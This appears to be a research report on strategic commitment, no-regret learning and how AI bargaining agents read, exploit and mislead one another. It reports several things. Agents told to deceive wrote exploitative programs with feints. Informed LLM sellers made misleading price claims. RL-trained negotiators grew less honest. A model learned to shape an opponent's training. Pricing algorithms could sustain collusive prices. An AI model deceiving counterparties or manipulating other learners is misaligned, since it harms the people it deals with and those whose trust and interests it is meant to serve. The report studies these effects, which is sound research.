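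If two agents are dividing $100 and one learns that the other has committed to demanding $90, it does best to accept the remaining $10. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's demand. It may even want to commit before thinking carefully about the other agent, since it might predict the demand and give way. This is called the commitment races problem. Agents gain by committing early, when they know least, so competing to commit first produces policies that are out of date almost from the start.

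Making commitments easy to verify could shorten the dangerous delay. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* doubts that advanced AI systems as large and messy as today's neural networks will be able to read each other's intentions well. It notes that scientists, whose brains are far larger, can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. Simple automatic devices, such as the nuclear control systems presumably built by the Soviet Union that could respond to sensor readings alone, are easier to verify. But a device simple enough for an enemy to trust will ignore anything its sensors don't measure.

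Conditional commitments are one answer to the race. DupocBot, for example, cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other side will too. Similarly, an AI could demand 60% of a resource unless it finds that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that this might fail because the other side has a reason to demand more if it knows the agent will back down. The agent may therefore prefer an unconditional demand. DupocBot avoids this problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma because both sides can agree on what cooperation means, but agents dividing a resource may disagree about what share is fair.

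### Updateless reasoning and its critics

Another proposal is to build agents that don't need to race. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best given what it believed before it learned anything about its situation, even if a different action looks better now.

The standard illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment that Kovařík and colleagues compare to their trust game. A driver who is very good at predicting what people will do finds a traveller stranded in the desert. She will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. A traveller who decides afresh in town wouldn't pay, because paying no longer benefits him, so the driver leaves him behind. An updateless traveller pays, because paying is part of the policy that gets him rescued.

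The same reasoning can discourage threats. If an agent's policy is to refuse any demand for $90, nobody gains by committing to such a demand. The agent doesn't have to commit first, because it responds to an early commitment the way it would have planned to beforehand.

The main objection is that the policy can only be as good as the agent's initial beliefs. Other agents are complicated, and beliefs formed before meeting them may leave out whatever matters most. Two updateless agents could each initially believe that stubbornness usually works, and then clash without either reconsidering. An agent that refuses all threats is also still harmed when a counterparty has already bound itself to carry one out, even though the threatener gains nothing.

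Defenders of updatelessness can correctly answer that an updateless policy may include instructions to learn and adapt, so the agent can behave exactly like an ordinary learner wherever that seems best from its initial beliefs. But those beliefs still determine when it learns. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats becoming updateless as itself a commitment, which an agent can also make too early.

### Safe Pareto improvements

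A more modest approach is to reduce the damage when agents make incompatible demands, as they sometimes will. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. It doesn't require the agents to agree on what is fair.

One way to do this is to use a renegotiation program. It makes the same demand as the agent's original program, but if the demands clash and the other side also uses such a program, it proposes a less destructive outcome. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, one agent demands 50% and the other 80%. Under the original programs, the second agent would set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, the agents still fight for control, but neither uses the device.

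Surrogate goals work in a similar way. An agent that expects threats can start treating something it doesn't otherwise value as if it mattered, and give in to threats against that thing exactly as often as it would have given in to threats against what it does value. If the threatener then targets that thing instead and carries out a threat, the agent loses much less.

These methods depend on the agents' demands staying the same. In the $90 game, suppose a new procedure gives each agent $5 after a clash instead of nothing. If each still demands $90 with probability 0.8, the average payoff rises from $18 to $21.20. But because a clash now costs less, each agent has a reason to demand $90 more often. In the new equilibrium, each does so with probability 0.89, they clash in 79% of their meetings, and the average payoff falls to $14.44, which leaves both worse off than before the procedure was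 introduced.

The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this problem. It expects agents to accept such an arrangement only if taking part doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, and says it is still an open question how to define this condition. Agents may also prefer different improvements and fail to settle on one. The organisation cites 2024 work by DiGiovanni and colleagues that gives conditions under which all agents would choose the same one, but it wants to relax or better understand some of the assumptions.

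Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, and a rule made for another purpose can prevent this. For example, a developer might reasonably forbid its AI to change its values without human approval, but the AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a conflict had left no humans to ask. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

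## Whether a policy that learns escapes exploitation

An agent that keeps updating so that its policy doesn't go out of date still has a standing policy, because its method of updating is a rule fixed in advance. For example, it might adjust its prices before each deal based on how its last hundred deals turned out. A counterparty who knows the method and has seen the same deals can work out what the agent will do next. The counterparty can also accept a poor deal today to change what the agent does tomorrow. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, note that learning programs already bid in advertising auctions and set prices, often against someone who plans ahead in this way.

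### Regret, and why a learner has to randomise

A learner's regret is what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, with the other side's moves unchanged, minus what it did earn. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other side does.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that its average regret falls toward zero. Suppose an agent chooses one of two suppliers each day, and a counterparty who knows the algorithm controls what each supplier's goods are worth. Every day the counterparty works out which supplier the agent will choose, then makes that supplier's goods worth nothing and the other's worth $1. After 100 days the agent has earned $0. Always choosing the better of the two suppliers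 would have earned it at least $50, so its regret averages at least 50 cents a day. More data doesn't help, because the counterparty can compute each new choice as easily as the last.

A learner therefore has to randomise. The best-known method is multiplicative weights. Each action starts with a weight of 1, which the algorithm multiplies by a fixed factor for every dollar the action would have earned. The algorithm then picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. If the factor is 2, and one supplier would have earned the agent $1 on each of three days and the other $1 on only one day, their weights are 8 and 2, and the agent picks the first supplier with 80% probability. The counterparty can still calculate these probabilities, but it can't know in advance which supplier the agent will pick.

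In practice the factor is much closer to 1, so that a few lucky days don't change the odds much. With *k* actions, payoffs between $0 and $1, and a factor suited to the number of rounds *n*, the average regret per round is at most 2√(ln *k* / *n*). With two suppliers, that limit is 17 cents a day after 100 days and 1.7 cents a day after 10,000.

Multiplicative weights is a mean-based algorithm, which means it favours whichever action has done best on average so far. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) defines an algorithm as mean-based if, over *T* rounds, whenever an action's total payoff so far is more than γ*T* behind another's, the algorithm plays the trailing action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as *T* grows. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. A counterparty can therefore predict such a learner's next move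 fairly well from these totals alone.

### How to train a learner and then profit from it

In the previous section, the agent with the published policy led and the counterparty followed. When the agent learns, the counterparty leads, because the agent's actions depend on what the counterparty has been doing. Deng and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a counterparty can get at least about the Stackelberg value per round from any no-regret learner by repeatedly playing its best commitment until the learner responds to it.

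It can sometimes get much more. The next table is a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the counterparty's payoff first.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterparty plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Counterparty plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The counterparty wants to play bottom while the learner plays right, which would give the counterparty 2. But a learner that expects bottom does better with middle, which gives the counterparty −2. Mixing top and bottom doesn't help. If the counterparty commits to playing top less than half the time, the learner's best response is still middle. If it commits to top with probability *p* between 50% and 91%, the learner plays right, but the counterparty averages 2 − 4*p*, which is never above zero in that range. Above 91%, the learner plays left and the counterparty gets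 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the counterparty plays top for the first 500 and bottom for the last 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest running total. Multiplicative weights would shift more gradually, but the result would be similar over a long enough game.

| Rounds | Counterparty plays | Learner plays | Counterparty earns | Learner earns | Learner's totals afterwards (left, middle, right) |
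|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The counterparty earns 900 points, or 0.9 a round, in a game where no commitment could earn it more than zero. It earns nothing in the first 500 rounds, but those rounds leave middle 500 points behind in the learner's totals. Once the counterparty switches to bottom, middle is the learner's best reply, but it doesn't catch up in the totals until the last round. The learner's running average is out of date, like a stale quote, but here the counterparty's own earlier play made it so.

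The learner's regret, the usual measure of its performance, is exactly zero. It finishes with a payoff of zero, and no single action played throughout would have earned more. Always playing left would have lost 450, and always playing middle or right would have broken even.

Hartline describes an earlier result by Braverman and colleagues (2018), who showed that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can design its auctions to capture the buyer's entire gain from trade.

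Finding the best plan is much harder than finding a profitable one. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that no efficient method can always come close to the best plan against a mean-based learner, even if the counterparty knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. This holds unless P = NP, which would make many seemingly intractable problems easy. The result does little to protect the learner in the example, because a plan with a single switch was enough to exploit it.

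### Swap regret and the protective theorem

Swap regret is a finer comparison. For each action the learner played, it counts how much the learner would have gained by playing the best single substitute in just those rounds, and it adds up these gains over all actions. In the example, no single substitute would have done better in the 550 rounds when the learner played left. But in the 450 rounds when it played right, middle would have earned 1 each time. The learner's swap regret is therefore 450, although its ordinary regret is zero.

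Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the counterparty can get no more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run, however it varies its play.

1. Sort the rounds into groups according to the action the learner played.
2. Within each group, the counterparty played some mixture of moves. If swap regret is low, the learner's action was close to a best response to that mixture, because otherwise a substitute would have earned noticeably more.
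3. In each group, the counterparty therefore earned roughly what it would have earned by committing to that mixture, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value.
4. The average over all the groups can't exceed that value either.

In the example, step 2 fails for the 450 rounds of right, which is a poor response to bottom.

Hartline explains Blum and Mansour's method for building a learner with this protection. The learner runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each action, and each algorithm learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner is likely to play that action. When the learner in the example moves from left to right, the algorithm for right has little history, so it soon detects that middle is doing better, and the counterparty's plan fails.

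This protection slows learning. The bound on average regret is larger by a factor of √*k*, so a learner with *k* actions needs *k* times as many rounds for the same guarantee. An agent choosing among 100 prices between $0 and $1 needs about 7,400 rounds to guarantee average ordinary regret of at most 5 cents a round, and about 740,000 to guarantee the same for swap regret.

For some learners, low ordinary regret is enough, without a separate guarantee of low swap regret. If a learner has only two actions, any swap amounts to always playing one, always playing the other, or exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the other two gains, so low ordinary regret guarantees low swap regret. Low ordinary regret is also enough when one side's gain is always the other's loss, because limiting the learner's losses also limits the counterparty's gains. Most commerce fits neither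 case, since agents have many possible prices and both sides usually gain from a deal.

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, proved the converse. If an algorithm incurs swap regret *R* on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a counterparty can earn *R*/2 more against it than the Stackelberg value. In that game, the learner's payoffs are copied from the sequence, and the counterparty's payoff in each round is half of what the learner would have gained by swapping. With the payoffs from the example, the counterparty would collect 0.5 in each of the 450 rounds when the learner played right, or 225 in total. The counterparty couldn't earn more than zero by committing, because a learner that best responds would gain nothing by swapping.

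A learner therefore needs low swap regret, and nothing more, to be safe in every game of this kind. But Mansour and colleagues build their game to fit the learner's weakness, so an algorithm without low swap regret may still be safe in the market where its owner uses it.

### What the protection leaves out

The theorem limits the counterparty to the Stackelberg value, but this outcome can still be bad for the learner. In the left-right game from the previous section, a counterparty who leads can leave a perfectly protected learner with an average payoff of 0.67, while the learner would get 2 if both sides moved at once.

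Learning from past sales also does little to protect a policy against counterparties who get news first. If the seller in the worked example at the start learned from its sales, it would soon stop charging 101. But it would still sell to informed buyers after each rise in value, because past sales don't show that today's value has changed.

Even when the Stackelberg value is zero, a learner may take a long time to limit its counterparty to that value. Hartline gives an example in which the learner gets 1 cent by refusing a certain deal and nothing by accepting it, while the counterparty gets $1 if the learner accepts. A learner with an average regret of half a cent a round could be accepting the deal half the time, which would earn the counterparty an average of 50 cents a round. Agents that are almost indifferent between options are easy to exploit in this way because their mistakes cost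 them too little to notice.

A learner that forgets old results faster can still be exploited. Online gradient ascent, which shifts the learner's probabilities a small step each round toward the actions that just did well, has low regret over every stretch of rounds as well as over the whole game. But Fikioris and colleagues describe a game with three actions on each side in which a counterparty exploits it by changing moves whenever the learner becomes certain of one action. The counterparty averages 1/2 per round, which is more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

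Fikioris and colleagues mainly study learners with budgets, such as a program that buys advertising. No such learner can guarantee low regret against every counterparty, because it can't predict whether it will do better by spending now or saving for better offers. They design an algorithm that still limits the counterparty to a budget-adjusted version of the Stackelberg value, plus an extra gain that becomes negligible per round. The algorithm also has low regret if the counterparty's behaviour stays steady for long stretches. It needs data on what every available action would have earned and cost, which a purchasing agent often lacks for the offers it turned down.

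Low swap regret may not protect a learner that has private information. Suppose a buyer knows each day whether an item is worth a lot or a little to it, and runs one algorithm with low swap regret for high-value days and another for low-value days. Mansour and colleagues show that in some games a counterparty can still beat the Stackelberg value against this kind of learner. One difficulty is that the buyer is now choosing a plan for both kinds of day. If it accepts half the time on each, it could be alternating between "always accept" and "never accept", or between "accept only when the value is high" and "accept only when it is low". The amount a swap would have earned depends on which pair of plans the buyer was using.

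Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, deal with this by taking the lowest regret over all the ways of breaking down the record of play. They prove that keeping this measure, which they call profile swap regret, low is both necessary and sufficient to prevent manipulation. The proof covers games with private information and extensive-form games, in which players move several times in sequence, as they do when bargaining. Efficient algorithms can keep profile swap regret low, but calculating it from a record of play is NP-hard. An owner could therefore choose a safe algorithm in advance but have no practical way to measure, from the record alone, how well another algorithm did.

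A learner that is protected against exploitation can also be easier for a counterparty to figure out. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) considers a counterparty who doesn't know the learner's payoffs and must find its own best commitment by playing. In one of the paper's games, finding it takes exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner, but far fewer against any learner with low swap regret, which responds more promptly to the counterparty's play.

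However, the learner may be able to mislead such a counterparty. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that a learner can keep its swap regret low while behaving as if it had different payoffs, punishing the counterparty whenever the counterparty approaches its best commitment. The counterparty then gives up that commitment, even if it received correct advice about what to play.

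### High prices without threats

A company that deploys a pricing algorithm commits itself to that algorithm for a while, and a competitor can set its own prices in response. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that competing sellers can keep prices high without threatening to punish anyone who undercuts them, and without any of them failing to maximise its profit. Economists have usually held that sellers need one or the other to keep prices high.

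In their basic model, two sellers with no production costs offer the same product at prices up to $1, and customers always buy from the cheaper one. Ordinary competition would push the price almost to zero. The first seller deploys a no-regret algorithm. Suppose the second picks a random price between $0 and $1 each day, without reacting to anything. If the first seller charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p* and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at 50 cents. The algorithm learns to charge 50 cents and earns an average of 25 cents a day. The second seller makes the sale on the other half of the days, at an average price of 25 cents, so it earns an average of 12.5 cents a day. Customers pay 37.5 cents on average.

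Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculate that with a better choice of random prices, each seller earns about 37 cents and customers pay about 74 cents. The second seller ignores what its competitor does, so it can't be threatening anyone. The first seller, which learns, earns far more than it would under ordinary competition, so it isn't a victim, and both sellers profit at the customers' expense. If the first seller's algorithm has low swap regret and the second uses its best fixed mixture of prices, neither can gain much by changing to any other algorithm.

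The second seller has very high regret because, with the first seller at 50 cents, it could have charged 49 cents every day and earned 49 cents instead of 12.5. But then the first seller's algorithm would soon have learned to charge 48 cents, and the price would have kept falling. Regret is calculated as if the other side's moves would have stayed the same, so a seller who wants to influence a learner has good reason to ignore regret. Brown and colleagues find that in almost every game where equilibrium requires randomising, at least one of two learners with low swap regret could do significantly better by switching to its best commitment.

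Prices do fall to the competitive level if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, or if both have low swap regret. Hartline and co-authors propose that regulators test sellers' price records for swap regret, which doesn't require access to source code. In the example, the first seller would pass this test and the second would fail, so a regulator who checked only the seller with the sophisticated algorithm would miss the cause of the high prices.

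### Agents that retrain on their own deals

If a company retrains an AI agent on the agent's past deals, the agent is also a learner, though its policy is fixed between updates. If each update weights old and new deals equally, a counterparty may be able to train the agent as in the three-action game. To rule this out, the company would have to take each of the agent's actions, such as renewing a contract without negotiating, and check whether a different action would have done better across the deals where the agent took it. Showing that the agent did as well over the year as any single rule would have isn't enough.

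The theorems cover algorithms that choose repeatedly from a fixed list of actions. Ordinary methods of retraining a language model have no comparable guarantee, and *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) found that a counterparty can exploit a model retrained with them. In its experiments, two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, played simple games against each other. One copy retrained after every 20 rounds to increase its own payoff. The other, called the shaper, retrained only after five such sets of rounds, to increase its total payoff across all five, so its training rewarded it for steering the first copy's updates.

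When both copies retrained in the ordinary way, they ended up defecting against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The shaper instead led its opponent into play that the shaper could exploit, both in that game and in matching pennies. The matching pennies result is more worrying because the game is zero-sum, so even ordinary no-regret learning would have protected the opponent in the long run.

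The shaper needed 200 to 300 rounds of training against the same kind of learner, far more practice than a supplier would normally get with one customer's agent. But a supplier who knew which model the agent used and how its owner retrained it could practise on a copy instead.

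## Whether present AI agents can read and exploit one another

Much of the theory so far assumes a counterparty that knows an agent's policy and responds to it perfectly. An actual AI agent has to work out the other agent's policy and then use what it has learned to get better deals. In experiments with models from 2024 to 2026, the first step was usually easier. Some general-purpose models bargained better when they had an information advantage, but many did not. Training made even small models much better at using that advantage.

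### Reading a policy from its code

The simplest case is an agent whose code is open. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed a language model 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, then ran the program to check the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, was right 87.6% of the time.

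The model remained accurate without comments or helpful names, scoring 88.0% after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84.2% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, did much worse when it answered at once (49.4% on the original code) but reached 80.1% when it reasoned step by step. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices. An opponent that always cooperates is one of the easiest to reason about, so these scores may overstate how well the models could predict a program's response to a more devious opponent.

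Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2, another 2025 model, write programs to play against each other. Before writing each program, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous match. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive wherever it helped. The deceptive agents' programs tried to exploit their opponents most often, and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score substantially better than their opponents.

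A likely reason is that each side could read the other. The agents instructed to play fair put most of their effort into countermeasures, and they could see what they had to counter. Program equilibrium also relies on mutual access.

### Recovering a policy from behaviour

A supplier will rarely see the code or instructions of a customer's purchasing agent, but it sees what the agent accepts and refuses. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a policy a language model can reconstruct from behaviour alone. The targets were 75 programs that language models had written for tournaments in poker and four games of movement and combat. The longest had more than 400 lines of code.

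In each of five rounds, the model watched the hidden program play 20 games. It could also write up to five opponents to see how the program reacted. It then wrote a copy of the program and revised it from round to round.

Rahmani and colleagues scored a copy by putting it in situations the hidden program had faced and measuring how far its moves differed from the hidden program's. They then calculated how much smaller this difference was than the difference for a simple starter program. For example, if the starter program got 50% of the hidden program's moves wrong and the copy got 14% wrong, the copy had closed 72% of the gap.

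Twelve models from 2025 and 2026 closed between 34% and 72% of the distance on average. GPT-5 (2025) did best, and in the snake game its copies chose the target's move about 85% of the time. GPT-5.5 (2026) reached 83% with more capable coding tools and more reasoning. Gemma 4 31B, a much cheaper model, closed about half the distance for six cents a target.

Stronger policies were no harder to copy than weaker ones. Agents also learned nearly as much by watching as by testing. GPT-5's average distance from its targets was 0.15 when it could write test opponents and 0.16 when it couldn't. Testing helped DeepSeek v4 Pro more, reducing its average distance from 0.26 to 0.20, while weaker models often wasted their tests on opponents that stood still or did nothing. An agent that refused to deal with anyone who seemed to be testing it would therefore probably hide little of its policy.

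Some features of the study make copying look easier than it would be elsewhere. The score counts each model's best copy from the five rounds, even though between 16% and 55% of the final copies, depending on the model, were worse than an earlier version. The targets also never changed and did not disguise their strategies. But many business rules are much simpler than a 400-line poker program. After a few offers, a counterparty can work out that the bargaining program described at the start of this report concedes a fixed fraction of the gap at each step.

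Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether having a recovered copy of a target helps a model beat it. Five models wrote programs to play against 20 of the targets and could revise them after each of five rounds of 30 games. The models had either the rules alone, the rules and a recovered copy of the target, or the rules and the target's true code. Over 540 tournaments and about 81,000 games, all five models won least often with the rules alone, more often with the copy, and most often with the true code. The researchers published these win rates as graphs without a table, so the exact size of the advantage is hard to determine.

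The advantage of having the true code was smallest for GPT-5, which found good counter-strategies by playing. Stronger models benefited greatly from the code at first, but the benefit shrank over the five rounds as they also improved without it. Weaker models kept benefiting because they barely improved without the code.

Rahmani and colleagues also report that a model gained most against the targets it had done worst against when uninformed. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, because they measure the gain by subtracting the uninformed win rate from the informed one, so any target against which an uninformed model had bad luck will show a large gain. The choice of targets also matters, since the researchers picked the ones with the most accurate copies. But they also told the models to write a robust program first and then use the opponent's code to refine it, which may have reduced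 the advantage.

### Why the less informed side did better in bargaining

In a combat game, a player who correctly predicts the opponent's next move usually knows what to do. Bargaining also requires judging how long to hold out. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether language models gain from knowing the other side's reservation price.

In their experiment, a buyer and a seller bargain over an everyday item such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both name a price and send a message. They trade at the midpoint as soon as the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The seller's reservation price for the rice is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00, so there is always a price that suits both. The surplus is the gap between the two reservation prices.

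Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran negotiations in which both sides knew both reservation prices, only one side did, or each knew only its own price and the range of the other's. The same model played both sides, in 80 negotiations for each condition. GPT-5.2 dates from late 2025 and the other four models from 2026.

Standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus. The opposite happened with all five models.

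| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both prices | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

When both sides knew both prices, each got between 43% and 56%.

Suppose the seller would accept as little as $1.40 for the rice and the buyer would pay up to $2.60. A seller that knows the buyer's limit could hold out for a price near $2.60. If the uninformed buyer instead gets 70% of the $1.20 difference, as in the table, it pays only $1.76.

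The opening offers help explain this. An uninformed buyer knows only that the seller's reservation price is at least $1.20, so it might open at $1.25, which this seller can't accept. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true reservation price in 66% to 71% of negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both prices. They conceded a lot afterwards but still finished ahead. Informed agents opened more modestly and gave up more than they did when both sides were informed, as if knowing that a deal was possible made them keener to settle. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed side's ignorance to a commitment, because it keeps the agent in a tough position that a better-informed agent would abandon.

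The informed agents tried to use what they knew. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. Another language model rated the informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Their dishonesty didn't get them a better price.

The design probably favours the uninformed side. A deal was always possible, and at least 97.5% of negotiations ended in one, so an agent risked little by asking for too much. If the two ranges overlapped, as they do in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, a tough opening offer could lose a deal that was only just possible. Each model also bargained only with itself, so the results don't show how an informed agent would do against a different model.

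Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) found something similar with a different kind of information. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery date, model, colour and warranty. Each agent had private priorities, but in some negotiations one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other's top priorities. Skilled negotiators would use such a list to give way on terms they care little about and ask for something valuable in return.

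The researchers ran 100 negotiations in each condition with Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models. They scored each side's result from 0 (the point at which it would walk away) to 1 (its ideal contract). When neither side had a list, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller had one, the buyer's average rose to 0.719 and the seller's fell to 0.402. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%.

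The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so the evidence that the list made sellers worse off is weaker, though it clearly didn't help them. A list of the seller's priorities raised the buyers' average by only 0.016.

Cosentino and colleagues examined the reasoning that the agents wrote before each offer and found that informed agents had understood the lists and soon described the other side's priorities correctly. Sellers then moved their offers toward what the buyer wanted, usually without getting anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was about the same as when the buyer gave way. The final price depended much more on the first figure mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

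The researchers then had each agent state, before every offer, what it would give and what it would ask for in return. With informed agents on both sides, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. Telling a model to trade concessions evidently doesn't get it to plan a series of them.

### Where better information did pay

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to what theory predicts. In the experiment, a supplier negotiates with a purchaser for up to ten rounds. In one version, the supplier's cost is $40 and the purchaser will pay up to $120. In the other, the figures are $70 and $150. The supplier gets one of four levels of information about the purchaser: none, a vague hint that the purchase is urgent, confirmation that it is urgent and that there are no other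 suppliers, or the exact maximum the purchaser will pay.

Suppliers that knew the exact amount took up to 56% of the surplus in the first version (a price of about $85) and 68% in the second (about $124). Huang and colleagues call this exploitation, but 56% is close to an even split, even though the supplier knew it could ask for nearly everything. In the second version, suppliers that knew about the urgency and the lack of alternatives reached almost no agreements. Each setting had only about three runs, so the experiment shows that informed suppliers can do well but gives little evidence of how often they do.

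*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It also bears more directly on standing policies, because the counterparty in its tests is a program with a fixed rule. The program's hidden reservation price, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) determine how likely it is to accept an offer and how much it concedes. A language model only puts the program's decisions into words.

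Thirteen models each negotiated with this program 1,800 times. When a deal was possible, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) captured 69% of the surplus on average. Twelve of the thirteen models captured more than half, while GPT-4o mini (2024) captured 19%. The best of three mechanical rules, which conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer, captured 39%, so the program wasn't simply giving money away.

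Zhang and colleagues then tested how much more information would help. They calculated how well an agent could do if it knew the program's rule, and measured how much each kind of information narrowed the gap between the models and that reference. Giving the models the correct odds for each hidden characteristic, based on the offers so far, closed 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and made GPT-4o mini slightly worse. When the actual characteristics were revealed, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20, both from 2026, closed the whole gap, and Opus did better than the reference strategy, which works with rounded values. GPT-4o mini closed only 2% of its gap.

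So some models can use an information advantage, at least against a program. In the rice experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 also knew its opponent's reservation price but still came out behind. One difference is that the program concedes toward its own reservation price at a rate that depends on its hidden characteristics, so an agent that knows them can judge when to wait. The uninformed agent in the rice experiment kept asking for more than the informed agent could give. Knowing a counterparty's policy is more useful than knowing its reservation price, and a fixed program's policy is much easier to anticipate than another language model's.

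How well a better-informed agent does also depends on which models are negotiating. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply contract negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how much demand there was for the product and the seller didn't. Buyers' average share of the surplus was 40% when OpenAI's models played both sides, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

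As in Anthropic's Project Deal, Liang and Xu found that a stronger model got better terms than a weaker one from the same company. The buyer's share against a GPT-5.2 seller was 37.9% for GPT-5.2 and 35.2% for GPT-5-mini. This pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to other companies' models, the worst result of any top model. A company that buys the most capable agent on the market may therefore still get poor terms from particular counterparties.

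The biggest influence on the split was the rate, stated in each agent's instructions, at which a deal would lose value to that agent with each round of delay. Both sides knew both rates, which accounted for about 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. A principal loses nothing by giving its agent a lower rate than the true one. This is a standing policy that can earn more because the counterparty knows about it, much like the public commitments of a Stackelberg leader.

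### How training supplies the missing skill

The models in these bargaining experiments had no special training for the task, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. While one side trained, the other stayed fixed, so the learner practised against a standing policy.

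Training an informed buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus, which would be 54 cents in the rice example. Training an informed seller raised it by 35% with one training method and 47% with another. With the second method, the average price rose above the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer lost money on average by trading.

The trained agents also became less honest. On the scale from 0 to 4, the informed buyer's honesty rating fell by 0.35 and the informed seller's by as much as 0.72. The reward did not include honesty, so the agents had learned on their own that misleading the other side was associated with better prices. Later tests with goods in higher price ranges showed the same pattern.

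When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model to play both sides, prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an even split. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and in some conditions the total gains fell by as much as 14% of the surplus. Two tough negotiators can leave both principals worse off, as in the earlier game where two agents each demand $90 of $100.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to extract much more from a fixed counterparty than it does by default. It doesn't prove that training would reverse the advantage of ignorance in the five other models, because Qwen3-8B had not shown that advantage before training.

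Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a model to work out private information as well as profit from it. A seller with one product negotiates with three buyers in separate conversations. The buyers' budgets are 40% to 55%, 65% to 80%, and 100% to 115% of the list price, but the seller doesn't know which buyer has which budget. All three open at 25% to 30% of the list price, so the seller learns almost nothing from their first bids. The seller can send at most seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer.

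The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-30B from 2025 as the seller. Its reward was its profit as a fraction of what a sale at the list price would have earned, with a penalty for breaking rules such as the ban on selling below cost.

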